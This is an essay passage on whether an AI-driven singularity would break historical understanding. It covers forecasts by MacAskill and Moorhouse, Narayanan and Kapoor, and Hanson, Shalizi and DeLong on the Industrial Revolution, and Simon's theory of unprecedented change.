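Their argument depends on how much research effort such a decade would need. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, which in their model sustains technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. To make technology grow ten times as fast, effort would first have to rise about 21-fold, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find. The total increase would be about 620-fold.

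In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after matching the human total, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. The scenario assumes that developers can't build larger training runs and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, so the forecast doesn't depend on a singularity in Ord's sense or an intelligence explosion in Good's. The margin is wide enough that large errors in the growth rates would not overturn the forecast.

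The model might be wrong, because research also needs laboratories, machines and time, and drug trials take years however clever the people running them are. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments. To allow for these delays, they raise the required increase to 10,000 times, which still leaves a factor of a thousand to spare.

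In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable possibility, in which extra researchers first do whatever can be done in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments that have to be run in sequence. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort makes technology grow only about thirteen times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this assumption their case "no longer seems clear". The forecast therefore depends less on the number of AI researchers than on how far thinking can replace waiting for experiments.

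The paper compresses the century after 1925 into ten years to show what such a decade would be like. The first astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. But people don't think or learn faster when technology advances faster, so the compressed century resembles a normal one in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

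### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean they expect AI to matter little. They describe this future as their median outcome but give it no probabilities.

Their main evidence is how earlier inventions spread. Narayanan (2026) recounts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that when electricity became available, factory owners replaced the big steam engine with an electric one, kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building, and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the assembly line, putting power wherever a worker needed it. Developing that arrangement, along with new training, hiring and labour laws, took forty years. The IMF (2025)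 gives a similar account of steam and computers, and adds that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

Narayanan sees the same obstacle in software. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, a team would finish only one and a half times as much as before. The obstacle is greater in medicine, where clinical trials often take ten to fifteen years and no breakthrough at an AI company would by itself shorten them.

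One reply is that AI could take over the other two-thirds as well, because it might redesign factories itself, which electricity never did. Narayanan answers partly that AI's reliability has improved slowly. He and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He also thinks people should refuse to let AI own and run companies. But he says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI that improves itself. The history of electricity is good evidence about technologies that people have to put to use, but much weaker evidence about one that could do the reorganising itself.

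The two forecasts are also about different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on how fast people and machines invent, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast inventions change ordinary life. A century's worth of discoveries could go largely unused for years while hospitals and builders worked much as before. To get from discoveries to changes in ordinary life, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots, and industrial output doubles every few years or even months.

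### The mixed record of 2026

AI made some remarkable discoveries in 2026. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, can develop a singularity in finite time. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Many of the results come with versions that a computer can check. Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of science, a judgement that now looks wrong.

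His broader view, that AI would do best where a computer can check the answer, has held up better, and proofs are the clearest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expected mathematics to speed up first. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about what will happen in fields that depend on laboratories.

Evidence about judgement in research is more useful, because the reply to the laboratory objection assumes that AI can choose good experiments. Narayanan and his colleagues give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a fairly open-ended problem in machine learning. Each problem comes from a finished paper that isn't yet public, so the agents can't look up the answer, and people who have thought about the problem for months can judge the agents' work. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists one from August 2026 called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".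 The essay rests on two case studies, which they describe as early evidence, and AI companies have released newer models since.

AI companies are adding AI agents to their research workforces. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 working days per human working day. That is a large change, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they contributed.

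None of this has to show up quickly in the economy as a whole. US output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year over the long run, which doubles it about every 35 years. If growth stayed near that rate, it would count against the view that capable AI would quickly make the economy more productive. It wouldn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose decade starts only after AI matches human researchers, perhaps with a lag of a few years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow noted that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their effect didn't appear there for nearly a decade.

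Both forecasts fit the record so far. The record would fit one better than the other if AI began to speed up work that depends on slow physical experiments, or if several more years of discoveries left productivity unchanged.

Forecasters disagree about as much as one would expect from the evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that AI research will soon run from start to finish without people. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he says he is reluctant to accept this and expects it to lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, then added, "We also might not." In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said he still expects the large effects to come over decades.

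### Could a break feel gradual?

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the singularity was already under way, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same in July. Altman had made the case a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and then explains why so little seems to have happened. In his account, people are amazed by each new ability, get used to it and soon demand the next. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but the curve is smooth, so "the singularity happens bit by bit". Altman expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

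The event horizon suits this argument as an image, because a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special on crossing its horizon but can't come back. The smooth curve suits it less well because, as Kurzweil conceded, an exponential looks the same everywhere, so people in the 2020s can't tell from the curve that a singularity began then.

People in the middle of a real explosion might not recognise it either. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. With their illustrative figures of 10 percent per improvement and a 5 percent risk of error, the answer is about 29. By then the system would be nearly sixteen times as capable as at the start, and about eleven of the seventeen months before the explosion would have passed. Inside AI companies, the change has come in stages.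 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote all their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces of it, and from 2025 had agents that sometimes wrote whole files.

A change can be gradual at every step and still divide history. Spoken Latin turned into French without any generation failing to understand its own children, yet Latin and French are two languages. Historians can say so without finding the year of the change, because the division depends on how different the start and end are.

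Latin changed over many centuries, however, and each speaker had to absorb only a small part of the change. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month, and expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". At the faster speed, ten years would bring 1,200 years' worth of research. People might find that manageable if most of the research never reached them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, or if AI managed it for them. But if they had to understand it and decide what to do about it, they would be like the people who are awake for less than two hours a day.

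Even a slow transformation would have an unpredictable long-term outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but decline to say what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Like Clark, they accept a prediction horizon, but they place it decades away, while Clark places it just beyond automated research. Their horizon moves back as people approach it, so people can still use the recent past to predict the next step, even when they can't use it to predict the eventual outcome.

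In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk raises a simpler objection to Narayanan: even if AI takes decades and people shape it as it spreads, something on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". Mounk is right that a slow change can still be large. It could also replace the subject of history, in Simon's terms. Narayanan hopes that people will work with AI as an operator works with a crane, choosing what to lift and where to put it. But they could hand over those choices one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the people in a company or a government no longer decided anything important, and this could happen while output per hour rose by 2 percent a year.

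## Would it be the first break in history or one of several?

In *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) estimates that human technology improved by less than 3 percent a century before the year 200 and now improves by about 2 percent a year. An early farming society therefore needed most of a century to make the progress we make in a year. If history has already been through a change of that size, a singularity might be the latest of several breaks, and we could learn something about it from the earlier ones.

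### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, or growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. Hanson used DeLong's estimates of world output but replaced the oldest population figures with genetic evidence, which suggests that about 10,000 of our ancestors were alive two million years ago.

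In the model, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Suppose it makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else hardly grows. After a century it is still only about a tenth the size of the rest, but fifty years later it has caught up, and from then on the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate. To allow for sharper and gentler switches, Hanson combined the old sector x and the new sector y with the formula

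output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a = 1, the two modes add up. A higher a makes the switch sharper, which Hanson interprets as the new mode replacing the old one. A lower a makes it more gradual, because the two modes help each other. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Began to dominate | Time to grow by 1 percent |
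|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | unknown | 550 million BC | 490,000 years |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 | 2 million BC | 3,200 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 | 4856 BC | 13 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 | 2020 | 33 days |
| A possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 | unknown | 3 to 6 hours |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will be as large as one of the earlier three. Hanson included brain size because a human economy could not begin until an animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved.

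In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson calls the switches to farming and to industry singularities. Each took less time than the old economy needed to double. The hunting economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, and the switch to farming took a few thousand. The farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so the next switch could take less time than that. In one example, growth first speeds up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

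A switch to an economy that doubles every two weeks would speed up growth by about the same factor as the switch from hunting to farming did, which makes a future break comparable with past ones. The timing is comparable too, if one counts in doublings instead of years. By 2008 the economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times under industry, so by that count another switch was overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the switch would come around 2075.

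An economist using this method in 1700, with Hanson's figures for hunting and farming, would have expected the next mode to double every three or four years and to arrive after nine doublings of the farming economy, some time after the year 3000. The speed would have been wrong by a factor of about four, and the date by more than a thousand years. When Hanson tried something similar with the data up to 1900, the model gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but had industry take over in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model is better at estimating speeds than dates.

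Even the speed now looks doubtful. When two modes contribute equally, the formula gives a growth rate halfway between theirs, which would have been about 5.5 percent a year around 2020. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2019. This affects the forecast, because its doubling times of one or two weeks depend on the 6.3-year figure. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson speeds up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250 and says the result is a week to a month, but it is three weeks to three months.

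Garfinkel's doubts about the early data also make it uncertain that the modes exist. In the last version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That caution seems about right for a pattern with two economic examples. The pattern gives a rough idea of how large another break might be, but it is poor evidence that one will happen.

### Has the singularity already happened?

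In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century. (The past light-cone of an event contains everything that could have affected it.) He wrote that it was over by the end of 1918.

Shalizi listed things people expect from a singularity and found all of them in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not foresee where it would lead. Human life changed so much that people lost their bearings. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and some people embraced the fusion of humans and machines. His examples of vast inhuman minds were the market system and modern bureaucracies, which process information on an enormous scale, keep expanding, and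 are indifferent to the people inside them, though he didn't think they were intelligent in the way we are.

That last item is the weakest, because markets do not design better markets, so Good's intelligence explosion has no real counterpart here. But the rest of the list is a problem for the view that such upheavals put an end to historical understanding, since historians routinely study the nineteenth century.

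DeLong (2013) makes the economic case for Shalizi's claim in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. For nearly all of history, most people hunted, farmed, spun, dug or built things by hand. In the richest places, few people now do any of this, and those who do mostly control machines. The others teach, nurse, entertain, do research and keep a very large division of labour running. In a passage that *Truly, it was the greatest century* (2022) reproduces, DeLong estimates that one worker in 2010 could do what took twenty in 1870. The previous twentyfold gain had taken about 8,000 years.

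DeLong also thinks the subject matter of history changed. Before 1800 an economy changed so little in a century that a historian had to look at about 500 years to see a difference. Wars, rulers and religions changed while the economy stayed nearly fixed. Since about 1750 economic change has driven everything else, and DeLong finds that the traditional methods of historians, who are not used to putting economics and technology first, help less than one might hope. This loss of guidance is real but modest, since historians could learn some economics.

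The date of the break is harder to settle. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong measures technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. If the population quadruples and average income stays the same, technology has doubled, because the same land and resources support four times as many people. The index is 0.062 for 8000 BC, 0.46 for 1500, 1 for 1870 and 27.1 for 2024. Technology therefore improved about sevenfold between 8000 BC and 1500, with the gains going into feeding more people, as in Kremer's model. This contradicts the common view that nothing happened before steam.

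The growth rate jumps most in 1870, from about 0.33 percent a year to at least 2.1 percent. At that pace, the index would have reached about 3 by 1918, roughly a tenth of its present value. DeLong calls his figures guesses and wouldn't insist on the square root, but on any similar measure, most of the change came after Shalizi's singularity had ended.

### One break in the written record

Other measurements show the same bend. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser looked for anything related to human well-being that scholars have estimated back to 1000 BC. He found estimates of life expectancy, income, extreme poverty, the share of people living in democracies, energy use and capacity for war. The last two are by the historian Ian Morris, who estimated them for the most developed societies in the East and the West, and counted food, fuel and raw materials as energy.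 The energy figures in the table come from Morris's charts, in slides from the Hoover Institution (2023).

| Measure | Before industry | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years |
| World income per person, in 1990 dollars | 90 to 200 | 6,539 |
| Energy use per person per day in the leading society | under 35,000 kilocalories (up to 1500) | over 200,000 kilocalories |

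Income moved up and down by a factor of about two for nearly three thousand years, then rose more than thirtyfold in two hundred years. Kurzweil's critics pointed out that any exponential looks flat and then shoots up on an ordinary graph, but that effect can't explain these figures.

However, parts of the flat stretch are assumptions. Muehlhauser had no early data series for life expectancy or poverty, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians seem to believe. The income figures come from DeLong and depend on population estimates. Muehlhauser also couldn't find long-run data on happiness, friendship or trust, so the charts don't show whether people's lives felt any better.

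Muehlhauser then checked whether the deadliest catastrophes had changed the long-run trends. He estimated that the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's population, and the First World War and the 1918 flu together about 4 percent, but the earlier trends resumed each time. He concluded that nothing else in recorded history comes close to the change that followed the Industrial Revolution. The strongest other candidate is the start of farming, which came before writing. Whether there has been a series of such breaks therefore depends mainly on whether farming counts as one.

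### What foragers and farmers can still explain

A forager 12,000 years ago could reasonably have guessed that people in the distant future would live much as the forager's own grandparents had. In Hanson's hunting mode, the population takes 3,200 years to grow by 1 percent, so this had been a good guess for a very long time. Then farming spread, and because farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, farming largely replaced hunting. Knowing where the herds crossed the river was little use once farmers had fenced the valley. Farming communities also grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity. Even people who kept foraging could not have learned from their own past how the farmers would affect them.

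Some of the foragers' experience still applies, though, as Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell discuss in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). People in small groups keep track of one another through gossip and by noticing who is allied with whom, and we still do this at work or in a village. Nobody can keep track of a million people this way, so large societies need markets, bureaucracies and elections, which reduce people to prices, categories and votes. A forager would probably understand why a committee has split into two factions, but not how a city of ten million gets its bread.

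A farmer in 1700 relied on different regularities: children would do roughly the same work as their parents, and better harvests would eventually lead to more people rather than richer ones. Both regularities failed within two centuries. But much else carried over. We still live on domesticated plants and animals, and landed property, taxes and written law all come from farming societies. Hanson's low value of *a* for the switch from farming to industry makes sense for the same reason, since better farming freed workers for the factories and the factories supplied the farms with machines.

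The switch also reached people at very different times. DeLong noted in 2013 that many people still lived lives hard to tell apart from those of their pre-industrial ancestors. The farmer's experience was still of practical use to them, two and a half centuries after the break began elsewhere.

So the past remained a partial guide after both breaks. Expectations that depended on how people made a living or how fast their numbers could grow failed, but those that depended on human bodies and minds held up much better, because farming and industry changed these very little. A child born to foragers and adopted by a family in a modern city will learn to read and may become an engineer.

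### The rise of humankind as a precedent

Vinge thought a singularity would remove even this background knowledge, because minds would change. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quotes him as expecting a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The Industrial Revolution was not a change of that kind, because people still did the work, even though the work was different.

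Hanson's table includes the rise of humankind, as the switch from growing brains to a growing economy. Growth sped up about 150-fold, which is not unusual compared with the switches to farming and to industry. On this reading, even the event Vinge described has a precedent, and the precedent was of ordinary size. But the figure compares the doubling time of animal brains with the doubling time of human output, and Hanson says that brain growth isn't obviously growth in output. There was no economy before there were people. His measure therefore works for comparing foragers, farmers and factory workers, but not for the rise of humankind, which is the switch Vinge had in mind. After another change of that kind, output might again be the wrong thing to measure.

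However, growth could speed up sharply without new kinds of minds. Hanson argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while energy, transport and farming each make up a small part. He thought the most likely route was to scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy might think faster than the original but would be no cleverer, and companies could make millions of copies cheaply. He expected them to do the sorts of things people have always done. If so, someone who knew human history well would still understand much of what was going on, even if the economy doubled every few weeks.

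### AI as a social technology

Developers make the AI systems of the 2020s by training them on an enormous amount of human writing, not by copying brains. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that this reliance on human writing is the most important fact about the systems. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know, and think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making.

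The comparison with markets shows how this works. The price of copper reflects the decisions of miners, shippers and manufacturers worldwide. Buyers don't need to know about a strike at a mine, because they see a higher price and use less copper. The price is a summary that leaves out nearly all of the detail but that people can still act on. A large model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

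If this is right, AI belongs to the series, and history is a good place to look for advice about it. Print led to worries about false information, and people gradually developed editing, peer review and libel law to deal with it. Bank deposit insurance is a similar response to the dangers of markets. People campaigned for a long time to get these safeguards and had to keep revising them. AI could still be important on this view, since Farrell and colleagues think that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

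In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi go further and call AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They write that the singularity began two centuries ago and is still going on, whereas in 2010 Shalizi had said it was over by 1918. The change makes the claim more plausible, because much of the growth came after 1918, but also harder to test, because almost any new technology can be counted as part of a revolution with no end date.

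The argument is stronger on where large models come from than on what they may become. Farrell and colleagues say that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from exploring the world, revising its beliefs and choosing new goals, since brains do all of this. In March 2025 they thought such systems were still very far from human abilities. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that markets also reveal things that no single person knew. But they compare large models with library card catalogues, and an AI agent that works on a problem for days, chooses its own next step and corrects its own mistakes is not much like a card catalogue. The more of the work such agents do, the less we can learn about them from the history of print and markets.

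### A disagreement about history

Hanson and Shalizi both start from the Industrial Revolution but interpret it differently, so they could agree on every fact about the nineteenth century and still expect different futures. Hanson treats the revolution as evidence that growth can suddenly speed up and might do so again. Shalizi sees it as the great break itself, with AI as one of its later consequences.

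Fisher and Severini divide the participants in the wider argument over AI into transformationalists, who expect AI with abilities as general as a person's to transform society, and skeptics, who don't. Some transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and others think it is only likely. Some skeptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts with different curves, while others think nobody should make such forecasts. Fisher and Severini attribute the disagreements mainly to different answers to three questions: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

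They picture the last of these as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the problems that hold up progress. The result is a singularity if each innovation makes the next one easier, or stagnation if bottlenecks multiply faster than people can solve them. Some evidence supports stagnation, including an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, but people who expect AI to do the research can accept that estimate and still expect a singularity.

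Fisher and Severini based this view on the writings of prominent people on each side and didn't survey experts, so they can't say how many experts disagree for these reasons. They also go too far in saying that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. People learn something about whether intelligence has to be biological each time they build a more capable machine, and a forecast with a date on it can fail, as the one from 1960 did. But their main point fits the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis well, since both used much the same list of milestones and drew different curves through it.

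These views of history may also affect what happens. Fisher and Severini warn that believing general AI is inevitable strengthens the rivalry that Vinge described. They write that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

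## Could people before and after the break understand each other?

Foragers, farmers and factory workers lived very different lives, but they were all human, so Hanson and Shalizi can both fit them into a single history. A singularity of Vinge's kind would remove that common element. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon calls this "unprecedented change" and has worked out in the most detail how it would affect the idea of history. He starts with where that idea came from.

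Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, follows the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who found that German writers of the late eighteenth century turned *Geschichte* from a plural into a singular noun for the whole of history. A single history needed a single subject, and philosophers chose humanity. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1784 that human reason could develop fully only in the species, not in any individual. The Marquis de Condorcet divided the progress of the human mind into ten epochs and put the tenth in the future. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels thought that class struggle drove history, but their story also ends with a united humanity. In each version, humanity passes through stages but remains the same subject, as a child who grows up remains the same person.

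In the later twentieth century, historians of gender and of colonialism objected that this "humanity" was mostly Western and male. They broke the story into smaller ones, each with its own subject, such as women or the people of a former colony. Simon points out that the prospect of superhuman successors brings the single humanity back in an odd way, because all people share the possibility of being replaced by them.

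Most of the philosophers' forecasts lost their followers after the Second World War, but Simon thinks historians kept the habit of explaining anything new by finding an earlier form of it. Max Weber, for example, traced capitalism to a Protestant work ethic. Simon calls this "domesticating" the new, and in *History Begins in the Future* (2018) he gives a case where he thinks it does harm. Scholars debate whether the Anthropocene, the proposed epoch in which people alter the whole planet, began 250 years ago with the steam engine or 11,000 years ago with human hunters. Simon thinks the earlier date hardly helps climate negotiators act.

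That complaint is only partly fair. A historian can trace the origins of something and still call it new, just as a doctor can trace a tumour to one altered cell without treating it as harmless. Simon's theory is better supported where he argues that some changes would leave the story without a subject.

### A change of the subject

Simon calls unprecedented change "a change of the subject", whereas development changes only a subject's condition. The table adapts his comparison of the two ideas of history from *History Begins in the Future*.

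| | Development | Unprecedented change |
|---|---|---|
| The future | fulfils something already present in the past | brings in a subject that has no origin in the past |
| Change | takes one subject through stages | puts a new subject in the old one's place |
| History as a whole | the unfolding of a single subject | a series of subjects, each replacing the last |
| Simon's examples | nation-building, women's suffrage | artificial intelligence, bioengineering, colonies on Mars |

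Simon calls the second kind of history the "disrupted singular". It is still one history, because its subjects follow one another in time, but no single subject is present throughout.

If history is a series of unprecedented changes, then unprecedented changes have precedents. Simon accepts this paradox and relies on it. He thinks we can make sense of something wholly new only by relating it to earlier occasions when something wholly new appeared. His theory is therefore less radical than its vocabulary suggests. A person who knows that subjects have changed before knows something useful about the next change, much as Hanson expects to learn about the next growth mode from the earlier ones.

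Simon also finds unprecedented change in how people now treat the past. Protesters at universities in South Africa and at Oxford demanded the removal of statues of the colonial politician Cecil Rhodes, and campaigners in Belgium tried to get the comic book *Tintin in the Congo* banned. Simon interprets both groups as denying that "we" are the people who put up the statue or enjoyed the book. He finds the same attitude in *The Last Utopia*, in which the historian Samuel Moyn dates human rights to the 1970s and argues that Greek philosophy, Christianity and the Enlightenment did not contain early versions of them. Simon calls such a past dissociated. People can still learn from it, but they mainly learn who they no longer are.

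These examples, however, are about identity rather than understanding. The protesters objected to Rhodes because they knew quite well what he had wanted, while many nationalists feel close to a past that they misunderstand. So a change of the subject doesn't by itself make the two sides unintelligible to each other.

### Disconnective futures

Expectations of the future are central to Simon's theory, and he later studied them with the historian Marek Tamm. Their paper *Historical Futures* (2021) opened a series of articles in the journal *History and Theory* about how people connect what they think happened with what they expect to happen. Simon and Tamm call a future disconnective if it seems to have lost all connection with the past, but they add that such a future still has some relation to the past and that people can still compare the two. Older kinds of future also continue alongside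 the new ones. For example, someone might campaign for equal pay as the next step in a long history of emancipation and also expect a superintelligence to make that history obsolete.

Simon is describing how Western societies now picture the future, not predicting a singularity. He notes that nineteenth-century socialists acted on a belief that society could be perfected, and that a historian can study the effects of that belief without sharing it. In *History Begins in the Future*, "unprecedented" describes how people perceive a change, not the change itself. Simon's evidence comes from films such as *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, from robotics laboratories, and from public arguments about whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This would still be good evidence of what people expect even if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

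Simon doesn't always keep to description, though. When he writes that, from the successors' point of view, "humanity is not posthumanity's past", he seems to be saying what would be true if they existed, which evidence about present expectations can't establish. The theorist of history Georg Gangl makes a related objection in *The Future Lasts Forever* (University of Oulu). He thinks Simon and Tamm confuse the relation between past and future with people's ideas about that relation. In his view, the future depends causally on the past however anyone imagines it, and only people's expectations have changed since the nineteenth century. Gangl would prefer to speak of imagined or anticipated futures.

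A superintelligence that nobody could understand would still have come from particular engineers, chips and data, and different ones might have produced a different superintelligence. So a future can be disconnective in Simon and Tamm's sense while the past continues to influence everything in it.

Other readers question how complete the rupture is. Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, a review of Simon's book, calls it groundbreaking but says it raises questions about politics, continuity and rupture that theorists of history have to face. Kleinberg (2024), in *True North*, an article in the same series as *Historical Futures*, argues that in politics, societies keep meeting new problems with old visions of the future that failed to solve the problems they were meant for. Kleinberg's view is compatible with Simon's, since Kleinberg is writing about social and political futures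 and Simon mostly about technology and the environment. But if Kleinberg is right, the new way of picturing the future has spread less widely than Simon's talk of a new historical sensibility suggests.

In *The Transformation of Historical Time*, Simon (2019) says that the old idea of history as a process and the new idea of history as a series of sudden events exist side by side and often mix. He adds that while the shift from one to the other is still going on, nobody can say whether it is itself a process or an event.

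Simon's later work develops both the radical and the moderate parts of the theory. In *Disconnective futures* (2024), he distinguishes futures that are merely uncertain from those that are unfathomable. A story that connects past, present and future can help people cope with uncertainty, but he argues that it breaks down when the future is unfathomable, and he hopes for ways of thinking historically without stories. Simon and Tamm ended their series with *The Opening of Historical Futures* (2024), which argues that the future is more open than ever because so many versions of it compete. In *Historical futures and the pull of the past* (2025), Simon argues that historical understanding limits the futures people can imagine. His latest book, *Plurihistoricity* (2026), is about conflicting ideas of historical change, including those in technological utopias, fears of extinction and demands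 for justice after colonialism.

The 2025 argument is a problem for the earlier ones. If history limits how people can imagine the future, then the futures they picture are never fully disconnected from the past. Vinge's essay and talks fit this well, since he had to describe superhuman minds by comparing them with people, and people with dogs and flatworms.

A 2022 essay by Simon, listed in Bielefeld University's *Recent Publications*, is titled "Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future". In the same collection, the philosopher Negarestani argues in *AGI as an Outside View* that any idea of a future intelligence has to start from what we currently take ourselves to be, and then revise it. Anyone who skips that step ends up with "negative theology", which describes God only by saying what God is not. The idea of a mind we could describe only as not human, not limited and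 not like anything we know would be equally empty. It would give us no reason to believe in a break, because we wouldn't know what we were supposed to believe.

### What historians need from the people they study

A change of subject would matter to historians because of how they learn about the past. R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher and archaeologist, gave the best-known account of this in *The Idea of History* (1946). He distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside of the event was that men and horses moved across a river in northern Italy, and the inside was that Caesar was defying the law of the Roman Republic. A historian who knows only the outside doesn't yet know what happened.

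To understand the inside of an event, the historian has to think Caesar's thoughts again. Collingwood gave the example of a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. Besides translating the words, the historian must see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the possible responses, and work through the reasons for choosing one. Collingwood called this re-enactment, and he meant it literally. He held that a historian and an emperor can think the same thought fifteen centuries apart, just as two people do when they follow the same proof in Euclid.

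Re-enactment requires a mind capable of the thought. If people could not think what their successors thought, they could know only the outside of what their successors did, such as how much energy they used or what they built. People would be like biologists tracking bird migration, which Collingwood didn't count as history.

His condition is too strict for much of what historians now do. Kremer could compare the Americas with Tasmania without rethinking anyone's thoughts, because nobody in either place intended a rate of population growth. Historians of prices, disease and climate also work largely without rethinking past thoughts. If re-enactment failed, these kinds of history would still be possible, and so would any comparison of size.

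After a singularity, the new minds that succeeded us would presumably write most history. For human history to remain a subject of study, they would have to be able to think our thoughts. Whether we could think theirs is a separate question, which matters to forecasters now and would matter to people who lived alongside the new minds and wanted to know what was going on.

### Incommensurable things can be compared

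Simon and Tamm also write that the reality after a singularity would be "incommensurable" with the reality before it. This need not contradict their statement that people can compare disconnective futures with the past. The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn borrowed the word from mathematics and made it famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side, which means that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths as exactly as we like. If the side is 70 centimetres long, the diagonal is just under 99, since twice 70² is 9,800 and 99² is 9,801.

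Kuhn thought something similar happens to scientific vocabulary. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn. No modern word or list of words can replace "phlogiston" in every sentence, because its meaning depended on other terms that chemists have also dropped or redefined. Joseph Priestley, for example, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". But historians can learn how these chemists used their words, as a child learns a first language, and then explain in modern English what Priestley was doing and why it was reasonable.

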